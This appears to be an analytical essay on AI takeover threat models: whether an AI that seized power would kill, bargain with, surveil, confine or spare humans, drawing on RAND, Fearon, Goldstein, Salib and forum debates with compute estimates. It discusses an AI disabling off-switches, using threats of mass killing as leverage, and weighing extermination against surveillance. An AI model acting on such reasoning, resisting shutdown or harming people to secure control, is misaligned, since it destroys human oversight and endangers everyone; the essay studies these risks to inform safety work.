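An attack can win an AI power and still leave many people alive. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND report, examines only whether an AI could kill every human, not whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, the lead scientist, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They then tried to disprove it by examining nuclear war, disease and climate change.

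The team found no plausible way for an AI to cause human extinction with nuclear weapons. Some people would probably survive even a war that used the entire world stockpile, and they could rebuild. Greenblatt guesses that a large nuclear exchange would kill under a quarter of humanity.

Disease was harder to dismiss, and the team neither ruled it out nor established that it was a likely extinction risk. Vermeer notes that a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. The survivors would include communities that had cut themselves off, and an AI would have to keep acting against them after society had collapsed. The team expects that the infrastructure AI now depends on would almost certainly have shut down by then, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*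 (2025).

Of the three threats, deliberate heating of the climate came closest to disproving the hypothesis. Ordinary global warming would leave people somewhere to live, but the team concluded that much more extreme heating could make the whole planet uninhabitable. They were unsure what an AI would contribute. *Extinction of the human species*, a scholarly review, is similarly cautious about the broader question, saying that extinction may seem unlikely but that nobody can rule it out.

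Across all three cases, RAND found extinction implausible unless someone deliberately sought it, and very difficult even then. An indifferent AI that aims to take power would have little reason to seek it. The isolated survivors who make extinction so hard are also the people least able to threaten the AI, and hunting them down would use resources for almost no gain in ΔP. The RAND findings therefore fit well with Greenblatt's doubts about marginal returns. They are much less reassuring about billions of deaths, because the team deliberately excluded catastrophes short of extinction. The team also warned that a small surviving population would be far more vulnerable to the next disaster.

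Critics of the report thought it had asked the wrong question, and saw no reason why an advanced AI should limit itself to three methods that human researchers had thought of. Their main objection was that people who seize power by force seldom kill everyone in the territory, and instead show enough strength to make further resistance look hopeless. The Netherlands, with some 9 million inhabitants, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or roughly one in every 7,800 inhabitants. An AI that won control in a similar way could cause human extinction later, by any means and at any speed it chose.

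Later events in the Netherlands support them. Germany murdered about three-quarters of the country's Jews, and it began the mass deportations only in 1942, two years after the Dutch surrender. Germany did not need these killings to defeat the Netherlands, and its victory made them much easier to carry out.

The objection is incomplete, because control gives an AI the ability to kill but not a motive. If an indifferent AI did have an instrumental reason to kill, however, such as preventing a later revolt or making room for industry, the difficulties that RAND describes would be smaller by then, since nobody could interfere.

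### Why people might not die quietly

In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, a page of brief posts on the forum LessWrong, Levin argues that an AI takeover would probably end either in relatively few deaths or in extinction. He puts the chance that an AI kills more than 1% but less than 99% of people at only 8%. One might instead expect many outcomes in which a large fraction of humanity dies and the rest survive, if an AI can take power with few deaths and needs little more killing to keep it.

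His main reason is that people would fight back. He finds it hard to believe that billions would die passively as a by-product of rapid industrial growth. People who saw that the oceans were about to boil would resist desperately. Either they would beat the AI before it gained a decisive advantage, or it would exterminate them to end the threat. For billions to die and the rest to survive, he argues, the AI would have to disempower everyone almost at once. It would also need an odd preference about people, strong enough for it to choose a non-lethal route to power but too weak for it to mind the deaths afterwards.

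An indifferent AI could meet the first half of that condition without having the preference. It might take power peacefully because a fight was too risky, and later let people die because none of its goals depended on their survival. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the AI spares people for a time without caring about them. Levin is more convincing about the disempowerment. If people could still fight when the damage began, an indifferent AI would have to account for their resistance, and it might slow its growth or attack first.

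Levin also argues that societies resist damage well up to a point and then fail suddenly. Hospitals and drug factories keep deaths in an epidemic low until there are too many patients, and then deaths can rise more than tenfold. An army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy, but the massacres begin once it loses. He expects human defences against a hostile superintelligence to fail in the same way, because losing power grids, hospitals and supply chains would leave people much more vulnerable to further harm.

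This seems right about how large disasters can accelerate, and it fits the Dutch case. But a collapse of defences does not guarantee that everyone dies. The RAND team studied the stage after collapse and found that the last survivors would be very hard to reach. Levin would answer that a superintelligence could become powerful enough to kill humanity many times over, much as nuclear weapons gave people a power to destroy cities that they had lacked for thousands of years. His argument also doesn't require everyone to die, because his category of near-total loss includes outcomes where a tiny remnant lives under the AI's complete control.

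His comparison with air accidents is weaker. Most airliner accidents kill nobody, and of those that kill someone, about half kill everyone on board. Few kill an intermediate share, because only a narrow range of speeds and angles produces forces that only some passengers survive. Levin calls the analogy loose. The passengers on an airliner all go through the same crash, but eight billion people live in different climates, under different governments, and at different distances from anything an AI might want. Past wars and epidemics have often killed a large fraction of one population and very few people in another.

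Levin also doubts that a rogue AI would weigh its options as carefully as most of these arguments assume. He writes that when current AI systems defy people, they have usually lapsed into a hallucinatory, psychotic or self-consciously malicious persona. An advanced AI in such a state might attack even at great risk to itself, undeterred by the prospect of provoking resistance or losing its human workers.

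The argument about resistance also leaves out surrender. The Dutch surrendered because they thought most of them would live if they did, and that fighting on would only get more of them killed. People who expected an AI to exterminate them whatever they did would have no reason to surrender. If people believed the AI would let them live, many might surrender, and the AI would avoid the remaining risk and damage of the war.

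## When both sides would gain from avoiding war

An AI and humanity could in principle strike a bargain before any fighting started, on better terms than surrender, because war would destroy things they could otherwise divide. Under the decision rule, such a deal would make the non-lethal plan more valuable to the AI, because it would get part of what it wanted without risking defeat.

James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational states ever fight when they know the losses war brings. He imagines two people dividing $100. If they fight instead of agreeing on a split, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each, and both do better with any split that gives each more than $30, such as $31 and $69. Fearon argues that explaining a war requires explaining why the two sides failed to reach a deal of this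 kind.

Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), applies the same model to AIs with roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with people's. He finds that a deal would usually exist, but that an AI and humanity would be unusually bad at reaching or keeping it.

### The range of possible deals

Let p be the AI's chance of winning a war and d the share of all resources that the war would destroy. The winner takes whatever is left. The AI can then expect p(1 − d) from fighting, and humans can expect (1 − p)(1 − d). Each side will accept any deal that gives it more than that. If x is the AI's share, both sides prefer a deal to war when

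**p(1 − d) < x < 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)**

Goldstein's paper gives the upper end as (1 − p)(1 − d), but that is the humans' share, not the AI's. The version above follows from the payoffs in Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). The bargaining range, the distance between the two ends, is exactly d, so the sides are bargaining over what the war would have destroyed.

Suppose the two sides are evenly matched and war would destroy 20% of everything. The AI would accept any share above 40%, and humans would let it have up to 60%. Now suppose the AI has a 99% chance of winning and war would destroy only 1%. Both sides would then prefer a deal to war if the AI got between 98.01% and 99.01%, which would leave humans with about 1% to 2%.

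A deal in that range would avoid a war but might not avoid mass deaths. Eight billion people would fill about 4% of the world's land at the population density of Bangladesh, about 1,300 people per square kilometre. If the dispute were over land, a 2% share would hold fewer than half of them at that density.

The model also treats humanity as a single player. Real negotiators would be governments or companies, and a government might accept terms that protected only its own citizens. Fearon sets aside wars in which leaders enjoy the benefits while soldiers and citizens suffer, though he thinks such wars are very important in practice. Leaders could also agree to a peace that benefits them while their citizens suffer.

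### Who bears the cost of human deaths

In the model so far, war destroys resources from a common pot. Fearon's own version instead gives each side a separate cost of war, measured as a fraction of what is at stake. The AI's share in a peaceful deal can then fall anywhere from p minus the AI's cost to p plus the humans' cost.

Only the humans would count human deaths as a loss. Suppose the AI has an 80% chance of winning, and in a war each side would lose the equivalent of 5% of what they are fighting over through damaged equipment and lost production. Both would accept any deal that gave the AI between 75% and 85%. If people also count their own deaths as a loss worth 10%, the range becomes 75% to 95%.

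The AI would still fight if people offered it less than 75%, however many of them would die. But people would now give up as much as 95% to prevent the war, and an AI that negotiated skilfully could get most of that. Their concern for one another makes a deal easier to reach, but probably makes its terms worse for them.

An indifferent AI could therefore use the threat of killing to win concessions. It gains nothing from the deaths themselves, but people will concede more if they expect more deaths. Nobody dies if the threat works. However, Fearon notes that states sometimes fight over one dispute to build a reputation that will help them in others, and an AI facing many governments might similarly destroy one city to persuade the rest to concede.

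### Disagreement about who would win

If both people in Fearon's example are certain of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy them. Smaller disagreements can also rule out a deal. Take the AI's estimate of its own chance of winning, and subtract the humans' estimate of the AI's chance. No deal exists if

**the difference > d / (1 − d)**

If war would destroy 20% of resources, the two sides' estimates of one side's chance of winning must differ by more than 25 percentage points before a deal becomes impossible. If it would destroy 1%, a difference of just over one point is enough. So the less destructive a war would be, the more closely the two sides have to agree on that chance to reach a deal.

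Goldstein expects the two sides to disagree widely about their chances of victory. People measure AIs with benchmarks, and nobody knows how to turn a benchmark score into a chance of military victory. The sides would have no earlier wars with each other to learn from, they might analyse the same evidence in very different ways, and people have little insight into how an AI would pursue its goals. He also expects many people to assume that AIs will always be docile. Anyone who believes that will put the humans' chance of victory at about 100% and see no reason to negotiate.

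Each side could try to correct the other's mistake, but revealing the truth can weaken the side that reveals it. Before the war of 1904, Japan's leaders were willing to compromise, and they rated their army more highly than the Russians did. Fearon points out that Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and that explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work. An AI would have the same problem. If it proved its strength by breaking into a power grid, engineers would repair the weakness it had used.

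### Promises that lose their value

Even when both sides agree about the odds, they may fight because the odds are about to change. Suppose an AI and humanity will divide one unit of resources this year and another next year, and the winner of a war this year would take both. Humans have a 70% chance of winning now but only a 10% chance next year. If they would lose the equivalent of 0.2 units by fighting, a war now is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.2, or 1.2 units, to them. If they wait, the AI can offer them all of this year's unit, but next year it would have to give them at most a tenth of a unit, because they could not expect more from a war. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.1 units, so they attack now.

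Political scientists call this preventive war. According to Fearon, the declining side fights because it fears the peace it would have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't fear a later attack. Goldstein mentions Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor to stop Iraq from acquiring nuclear weapons.

He expects AIs to be the rising side because developers keep training them with more data and computing power, some abilities appear suddenly, and AIs increasingly help to build better AIs. An AI that foresaw a human attack might strike first. It could also promise not to exploit its future strength, but an indifferent AI would keep that promise only while doing so served its goals, and it would lose little by breaking it once it had secure control.

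Powell traces several kinds of war to large, rapid shifts in power. If power shifts slowly enough, the stronger side can keep adjusting its offers, and each new offer can still be better than fighting. Slower AI progress would therefore help in this respect even if AIs eventually became just as powerful.

Some deals would themselves shift power. An AI that let people install an off-switch would be weaker in every later negotiation, and so would people who let the AI improve itself. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise, since even limited permission to self-improve would shift some power to the AI. Powell argues that when a prize cannot be divided, the sides could still draw lots for it, but the loser would then have to hand it over. An AI that lost a draw over the off-switch would have to accept the switch while it was still able to refuse.

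Advanced AIs might be able to make promises that humans cannot, according to *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, a 2026 post about AIs bargaining with one another. That would help people only if they could check what an AI had committed to. People currently cannot read an AI's goals reliably, so they may be unable to tell a sincere promise from a false one.

### Civilians and the limits of war

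Goldstein also considers how bad a war would become once it began. Human enemies often observe limits, such as staying on their own side of a river or not using gas, sometimes without any formal agreement. The economist Thomas Schelling explained this with focal points, which are solutions that each side expects the other to choose because they stand out. If you ask people to name the same positive number as a stranger without conferring, most will say 1. In war, coastlines, borders and the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons can serve as focal points.

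Limits last longer when both sides have something similar to lose. In 1962 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, proposed aiming nuclear weapons at an enemy's forces instead of its cities. He thought this would give the enemy the strongest possible incentive to spare American cities in return.

An AI may have no equivalent of a civilian. A human army can spare nurses and children because they are plainly not soldiers, but any copy of a general-purpose AI might be able to switch from running a factory to running a drone squadron within hours. People would then have no separate group of harmless AIs that they could offer to spare in exchange for the safety of their own civilians. Even if such a group existed, an AI with backups might not mind losing it. Reciprocity matters more with an indifferent AI than with human soldiers, who may also hold back out of pity or shame.

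Geography makes the problem worse. Some data centres are in or near cities, so people might be unable to destroy the AI's hardware without killing large numbers of their own civilians. Goldstein adds that distance normally weakens an attacker, which helps keep the peace between countries on different continents, but there may be little distance between people and AIs that run on computers among them.

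This arrangement could also protect some people. An AI whose data centre stood in a city would have a reason to keep the residents alive, because their presence would deter a bombing. It would also avoid weapons that might damage its own machines. Neither reason would stop it from using disease. It would also lack the usual fear of retaliation with the same weapon, because germs do not harm computers.

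Goldstein represents the choice between limited and total war as a stag hunt, a game in which both players do best if they cooperate, but cooperating is risky because the other player may not. The table gives one side's payoffs, and the other side's are the same.

| This side's choice | Other side fights a limited war | Other side fights a total war |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limited war | 0.4 | 0 |
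| Total war | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Let q be the chance that the other side fights a total war. Limited war is then worth 0.4(1 − q), and total war is worth 0.3(1 − q) + 0.1q, so limited war is worth more only if q is below one half. For example, limited war is worth 0.3 and total war 0.25 at q = 0.25, but at q = 0.6 limited war is worth 0.16 and total war 0.18. So each side may abandon restraint purely because it expects the other to do so.

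Fearon doubts that a stag hunt alone could start a war between two states, because they could talk to each other. Talking should help here too, although the sides would still need limits they could both recognise and observe.

Goldstein's numbers depend on a more doubtful assumption, that the AI loses as much from total war as people do. An indifferent AI would prefer limited war only if limited war better protects its own equipment, workers or chances of winning. Suppose a virus would kill most people and leave the machines untouched, so that total war against a restrained enemy is worth 0.45 to the AI instead of 0.3. Total war would then be the AI's better choice whatever people do, even if they promise restraint.

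### Goldstein's remedies

Goldstein's proposals address these causes of war. Better tests of AI abilities, more research into how AIs work, and building AIs that reason about evidence as people do would reduce disagreement about who would win. Limits on the growth of AI abilities, especially on AIs improving AIs, would reduce sudden shifts in power.

To create focal points, he suggests keeping civilian and military AIs clearly separate, or giving AIs a territory of their own, such as Antarctica. He also revives the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 idea for nuclear war, in which each side publishes a list of what it would destroy in response to each attack. People might announce, for instance, that they would destroy a particular group of an AI's computers for every city it destroyed.

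Listing computers that people would destroy if the AI killed civilians looks the most useful of these against an indifferent AI, because it relies on the AI valuing the computers, not on it caring about civilians. The threat would work only while people could still find and destroy those computers. A separate territory for the AI would move data centres out of cities, but it would also give the AI somewhere to build up its strength out of human reach.

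Goldstein also proposes bringing AIs into democratic institutions, either within existing countries or in a democratic AI state, because many scholars think democracies almost never fight one another. It's hard to know whether this applies to AIs. If democracies keep the peace partly because voters don't want to die in wars, a state of indifferent AIs might not have that reason to avoid war.

### Property and contracts for AIs

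One of his remedies is now a detailed legal proposal. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. These rights are meant to protect humans, and the argument doesn't depend on whether AIs are conscious.

At present an AI is its maker's property. If their goals differ, the maker has good reason to shut down or retrain the AI, and the AI has good reason to resist. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each side can attack or ignore the other. Each gets a payoff of 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whether or not the other attacks, so they fight, although both would be better off at peace. A treaty could not solve this, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be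 left to hear the case.

Courts can enforce small contracts, however. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, then make many more such trades. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 of them are worth 5,001, slightly more than a successful attack. Attacking would end the trades, so both sides have a reason to keep the peace. Only giving AIs a right not to be deleted would work less well, because people would lose by respecting it, so AIs would expect them to stop.

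Rights would also give AIs something to lose. An AI that expects people to delete it has no reason to fear a fine, but an AI with property does. Governments could make the rights conditional on AIs fulfilling duties, such as not buying weapons and not improving their own abilities without supervision.

The result depends on trade having no foreseeable end. An AI that expects to need people for only another 1,000 trades can collect its 3,000 and then attack. People who foresee this have a reason to attack first, which gives the AI a reason to act before they do. Salib and Goldstein accept that AI rights would stop protecting people once human labour and resources were worth nothing to AIs. Like Noah Smith, they think comparative advantage could delay this for a very long time, as long as AIs are short of chips and not of energy.

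Discounting matters more than they allow. They leave it out and say that it would generally just mean more trades were needed. But if an AI values each trade 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000. The series is worth more than 5,000 only if the discount is below 0.06% per trade. That limit allows a high annual discount rate if the AI makes thousands of trades a year, but only a very low one if it makes a few.

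Another objection is that rights would let AIs grow rich enough to win a war. Salib and Goldstein reply that war is almost certain without rights, so at worst rights delay it, though they concede that a delayed war could be deadlier. Their reply depends on that prediction of near-certain war. An AI that would otherwise have waited, for fear of provoking people, might use its new wealth to become independent of them sooner. Even with rights, their game still has an outcome in which both sides attack because each expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein want to grant rights early, while people could still refuse, to show AIs that humans mean to cooperate.

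### Whether humans could threaten enough damage

The largest share that people can get from any deal equals their chance of winning a war plus the share the AI would lose by fighting. If the AI is certain to win, people can keep 5% of the world's resources only if they are able to destroy or deny the AI about 5% of what is at stake.

Salib and Goldstein suggest a "dead hand", an automatic system that would cripple advanced chip production if an AI attacked. Chips are a good target because AIs need them far more than people do. Even an unreliable off-switch would help, because a modest chance of being shut down would make an attack less worthwhile for the AI.

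Threats like these would probably work best while AIs still depended on a handful of chip factories. An AI with stockpiled chips and factories in many places would be much less vulnerable, and even all the world's nuclear weapons might not destroy enough of its property for the threat to secure people a decent share. The AI would also have a strong reason to disable the dead hand before doing anything else, because the dead hand would threaten it.

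Goldstein limits his analysis to AIs of roughly human-level power because the costs of conflict shrink as power becomes more unequal. He concedes that his model doesn't apply to people who step on anthills. If an AI could reliably overpower humanity, he and Salib write, "We are dead either way," whether or not people grant it rights. A commenter on *Will AI and humanity go to war*, the forum post that introduces Goldstein's paper, had always pictured an AI catastrophe as something like a hurricane or an asteroid, which nobody can negotiate with.

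As the AI's chance of winning approaches 100% and its losses from war approach zero, the range of deals does narrow, and the largest share that people can demand approaches zero. But the model covers only what people can extract by threatening war, and an AI strong enough to ignore their threats would still need a reason to attack.

One possible reason to fight is that the AI could then stop guarding against people. The simple model assumes that keeping the peace takes no resources, but Powell points out that a state at peace may have to pay for its defences for ever. It may prefer to fight if those defences would cost more than a single attempt to remove the threat. Similarly, an AI that left people with armies, laboratories and computers would have to go on watching them.

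## Removing humans as a threat: killing compared with surveillance

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argued that people who had built one superintelligence could build another. He granted that humans alone might have no chance against a superintelligence, but thought the next one they built could be a real opponent. Killing people seemed easier to him than monitoring them so thoroughly that the AI could detect and stop every such project while they tried to evade it. It also seemed easier than making all of the AI's infrastructure strong enough to withstand whatever they came up with.

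This gives an indifferent AI a reason to kill people who own nothing it wants. But Soares compares killing with only two alternatives, both very demanding, and he doesn't estimate what either would take. An AI could also watch only the people most able to harm it, confiscate their chips, or confine them. Whether any of these would be enough depends on how sure the AI has to be that people are harmless.

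### How much certainty the AI needs

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued in a forum discussion that an AI with 0.1% of its concern devoted to human welfare would spend 0.1% of its resources on keeping people alive only if it were also 99.9% confident that they posed no threat to everything else it cared about. People might find a flaw in its computer security, or build a new AI on chips the first one didn't control. Byrnes asked how people could convince the AI, even after a bloodless coup, that they weren't planning a counter-coup.

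Another participant thought this overestimated people, because an AI that spent a thousandth of its resources on humans would have about a thousand times as much as they did, and it could redesign its software and hardware from scratch. Byrnes answered that a superintelligent AI would not be omniscient. He imagined one with copies around the solar system, provably secure code, robot armies at every physical access point, and a team of its own copies searching for weaknesses. The copies would still need some way to receive updates or share what they learned, and humans might think of an attack on that channel that the AI's team had missed. He added that some inmates escape from prisons even though prisons leave them very few tools.

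Prison escapes are good evidence that guards overlook things. In 2015 the Mexican drug trafficker Joaquín Guzmán left a maximum-security prison through a tunnel about 1.5 kilometres long, which started in his shower, out of view of the camera in his cell. But Guzmán had rich accomplices outside and guards he could bribe, and Mexican marines recaptured him six months later. An AI would only need to prevent the much rarer escapes that end with people taking back power.

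Another participant objected that if an AI can't tolerate humans because they might surprise it, it should be far more worried about any weaker AI, and would have to destroy all of those too. If it can monitor a rival AI well enough to live with it, it can presumably monitor people, who would have to talk to one another to plan an attack because no one person has all the necessary skills. Someone replied that such an AI would indeed have to destroy weaker AIs, and took this as a reason to expect that a single AI would end up in charge.

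Byrnes was discussing an AI that cares a little. For one that doesn't care at all, the threshold follows from the decision rule. Let r be the AI's chance of losing control if it spares people and guards them, minus its chance of losing control if it kills them. For this choice, r is the same thing as ΔP, so the AI kills if

**r > (C − R) / V**

As before, V is the value of control and R is whatever the deaths free up. C is now the resources needed for the killing, plus the useful work lost when people die, minus the guarding the AI no longer has to do.

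Suppose V is 1,000 units and C − R is 1 unit. The AI then kills people if sparing them adds more than 0.1% to its risk of losing control. Byrnes's AI has the same threshold because it values people at a thousandth of everything else, which adds 1 unit to C. An indifferent AI has only practical reasons to spare people. If those reasons are worth 0.001 units, the threshold falls to one in a million. If guarding people forever would take more resources than killing them, and they had nothing useful to offer, C − R would be negative, and the AI would kill them even if they were harmless.

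The rule also corrects the assumption behind the 99.9% figure that killing is perfectly safe for the AI. An extermination can fail, and the survivors would have every reason to fight. Suppose the AI has a 0.3% chance of losing control if it guards humans and a 0.25% chance if it tries to kill them. Then r is only 0.05%, which is below a threshold of 0.1%, so the AI would guard them.

### The computing needed to watch everyone

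Another participant in the discussion suggested that an AI could constantly monitor all humans, using AIs smarter than the people they watched, so that nobody could discuss or even write down a plan unnoticed. The reply was a rough calculation of whether a newly victorious AI would have enough computing power to do this.

The calculation measures reading in tokens, the pieces of text that language models process, each about three-quarters of an English word. It calls the AI "GPT-6", which was then a hypothetical name and doesn't refer to the model that OpenAI later released. The AI has the hardware that trained it, which got through the equivalent of 2 × 10¹⁵ tokens in six months. Running a model takes about a fifth as much computing per token as training it, so the same hardware could read 10¹⁶ tokens in another six months. Six months of 30 days contain 259,200 minutes. For 8 billion people,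 that gives

**10¹⁶ ÷ (8 × 10⁹ × 259,200) ≈ 4.8 tokens per person per minute**

This comes to about 7,000 tokens a day. American and Mexican students whom psychologists recorded in the early 2000s spoke about 16,000 words a day, or some 21,000 tokens. So the AI could read about a third of what people said and nothing they wrote, with no capacity left to work out whether an innocent-looking sentence was code. If it watched only a tenth of humanity, it would have 48 tokens per person per minute, or about 69,000 a day, which would cover speech and a good deal of writing.

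The answer changes enormously if the AI has all the world's AI chips in late 2026. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Nvidia's Blackwell chips at the end of 2025 could read 160 billion tokens a second while writing 20 billion, if they ran Kimi K2.6, a large open model. The reading rate is the relevant one here because surveillance is mostly reading.

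Those chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. If the rest were equally good at this work, the total would be 400 billion tokens a second. Epoch AI finds that the capacity to run a model of a given size grows by a factor of about 3.4 each year. At that rate, the total would be 1.36 trillion tokens a second at the end of 2026. That is about 10,200 tokens a minute for each of 8 billion people, or about 2,100 times the forum estimate.

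The growth rate makes little difference. Li (*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, also published by Epoch AI) finds that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times and raw computing power 2.6 times. Those rates give about 14,000 and 8,000. Feeding the model much longer documents, which slows it down, cuts the original figure to about 4,000. All of these numbers are somewhat too high because they assume that older chips work as well as Blackwells.

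Two other assumptions matter much more. An AI capable of taking over the world might need far more computing per token than Kimi K2.6, and it might control only some of the chips. It would also have other uses for those chips, such as designing robots and running whatever it had seized.

| Assumptions | Tokens per minute, watching everyone | Watching one person in ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forum estimate | 4.8 | 48 |
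| All the world's AI chips, late 2026 | 10,200 | 102,000 |
| The same, with a model needing ten times the computing | 1,020 | 10,200 |
| The same, with a tenth of the chips | 102 | 1,020 |
| The same, with a tenth of those chips free for surveillance | 10 | 102 |

Three tenfold cuts are enough to bring the figure back to roughly the forum discussion's estimate. So the worry about computing power still applies to an AI that has just won with limited hardware, but not to one that controls most of the world's data centres. Even with limited hardware, an AI could reduce the computing power it needs by having a small model skim everything and pass only the suspicious parts to a stronger one.

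Reading is only part of surveillance. The forum reply called the logistics "super brutal", and that objection holds up better today than the one about computing. Many people have no smartphone, and anyone with something to hide can leave theirs at home. Cameras would help, but a single image typically takes several hundred tokens or more, so images would quickly use up the smaller budgets in the table.

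The AI must also be able to act on what it learns. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 employees and perhaps twice as many informers, together around one for every 60 inhabitants. Its officers knew a great deal about the opposition, but the regime still collapsed that autumn, partly because its leaders did not use the army against the crowds. An AI with excellent surveillance but few robots or loyal police could similarly detect opposition and be unable to stop it.

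### Watching a dangerous minority

The forum reply suggested watching only the top 10% of people. Even this may be more than an AI would need if it mainly feared that humans would build a rival superintelligence. Epoch AI puts the number of software engineers in the world at about 30 million (estimates range from 20 to 50 million). Most of them have never trained an AI, but their number can serve as an upper limit on how many people could do so soon. Spread over 30 million people, the original 10¹⁶ tokens would give almost 1,300 tokens per person per minute, while fast speech takes about 200. Even the weak AI in the forum calculation could therefore listen to every software engineer on Earth continuously and have most of its capacity left for their code and messages.

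Choosing the right people is harder. The list would have to include chip engineers, soldiers, and biologists who could make a weapon, and some of the most dangerous people might be ones the AI had never noticed. If it were wrong about only one in a million of the nearly 8 billion people it ignored, about 8,000 capable opponents would go unwatched. People who were harmless at first could also learn to be dangerous. A teenager with no training on the day of the takeover might be a competent programmer three years later.

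An AI might consider killing only the minority of people who could threaten it. Killing 30 million people would be one of the worst atrocities in history but would leave more than 99% of humanity alive. It would take much less effort than killing everyone, but it would also remove many of the workers a young AI most needs, because the people best able to build a rival are often those who can repair the AI's data centres.

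### Taking the chips

Soares assumes that people would keep the means to build a second superintelligence. But an AI would want those means for itself, so taking them from people would require little extra work.

AI hardware is unusually easy to find. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of the computing power brought into use since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that a little over 60 very large sites, some still under construction, account for the equivalent of 12 million Nvidia H100 chips, or about 27% of the world total.

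The rest would be harder to collect. If people hid one chip in a thousand, they would have the equivalent of 44,000 H100s, more than companies needed to train the leading models of early 2023. But to train a large model, they would normally have to run the chips together. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that a data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its chips alone. The hidden cluster would therefore use about 60 megawatts, as much as a small city, so an AI that controlled the grid would notice it.

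Smaller projects could stay hidden. Epoch AI's database counts dedicated AI chips but not the many graphics cards in ordinary gaming computers. Better algorithms might also let people train a dangerous system on far less hardware, and an AI that knew more about algorithms than any human would be well placed to judge how little hardware would be enough. Confiscation seems a good answer to Soares's argument in the short run, while a rival would still need an enormous data centre. It is a weaker answer to Byrnes, because people might find a security flaw or release a virus without building another AI.

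### Confinement

An AI could make surveillance easier by moving people into places without computers, laboratories or heavy machinery. It would then have fewer places to watch and could more easily spot anything people built. But it would first have to move billions of people, many of whom would resist. Confining everyone would also take farmers off their farms, so a large part of the population would starve unless robots had already taken over agriculture.

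In the South African War of 1899 to 1902, the British army moved Boer civilians into camps to stop them from helping guerrilla fighters. About 28,000 Boers died in the camps, mostly children and mostly of disease, although the army did not intend to kill them. Many thousands of Black Africans also died in separate camps. Conditions improved after the campaigner Emily Hobhouse publicised them in Britain and the government came under pressure to act. An indifferent AI would feel no such pressure, and would provide food and medicine only to the extent that this made its prisoners less trouble.

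Imprisoning people instead of killing them could still cause deaths on a huge scale. An AI indifferent to humans would choose between the two based on which left it safer and used fewer resources. If half the prisoners died, it would need fewer resources to guard the rest.

### Several guards for every person

A reply in the same thread, attributed to the researcher Carl Shulman, disputes Soares's suggestion that monitoring would be a burden. It says that an advanced AI society could assign several superintelligent AI police officers to every human. They would use little energy compared with what human bodies use, and far less than a trillionth of all available resources. The same AIs could run the humans' habitat and its machinery. They would need no special technology, because the AI society would already have secure computers and robots everywhere else and could make more of them.

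On present figures, using AI to watch people would take less power than their bodies use. A human body uses about 100 watts, so 8 billion people use about 800 gigawatts. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts the power use of all the world's AI computing at tens of gigawatts. Even 80 gigawatts would be only 10 watts per person, and the late-2026 estimate of 10,200 tokens per minute assumes that all of this hardware is watching people. Growing food also takes many times more energy than people get from eating it, because crops capture only a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on them.

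For now, chips are scarcer than energy. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that hardware produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on today's most capable models, or billions based on cheaper ones. Assigning three agents to guard each human would take 24 billion. An AI with 400 million agents could guard about 130 million people this way, enough to cover every software engineer but under 2% of the population. If capacity kept growing 3.4 times a year, going from 400 million to 24 billion agents would take another three to four years.

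Shulman's reply seems right about a mature AI civilisation, and it answers the claim that guarding people would seriously burden one. It gives less reason to think people would be safe from a completely indifferent AI. Such an AI would compare the combined burden of guarding people and keeping them alive with the one-off effort of killing everyone, rather than comparing guarding with upkeep, because it has no reason to do either. Like Arnault with the $77 in Yudkowsky's example, it would keep even a trillionth of its resources if giving them up gained it nothing.

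### From a weak AI to a strong one

As the AI's position improves, the balance between killing and surveillance shifts, sometimes toward one and sometimes toward the other. Just after it seizes power, the AI may have few robots and only some of the world's chips. Its surveillance would be poor, which would make leaving people alive riskier for the AI. Killing them would also be most dangerous at this stage, because it could turn wavering people into opponents and deprive the AI of loyal workers it still relied on.

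Later the AI might have enough robots to do without people but not enough power to ignore them. Greenblatt says in the Redwood Research notes that an AI whose takeover fell short of full power might slightly or significantly improve its odds of keeping the power it had by exterminating most people. One participant in the discussion with Byrnes found it plausible that killing a large fraction of humanity could raise an AI's chance of winning and surviving the first months by more than 0.1%. The same participant expected surveillance to be stable once the AI had robot armies and copies across the solar system.

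The table uses invented numbers, again with control worth 1,000 units.

| Stage | Risk of losing control if people are guarded | Risk if the AI tries to kill them | r × V | C − R | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Just after seizing power | 10% | 15% | −50 | 60 | Spares people |
| Self-sufficient but still vulnerable | 2% | 0.5% | 15 | 5 | Kills |
| Secure control | One in a billion | Almost none | 0.000001 | Close to zero | Depends on C − R |

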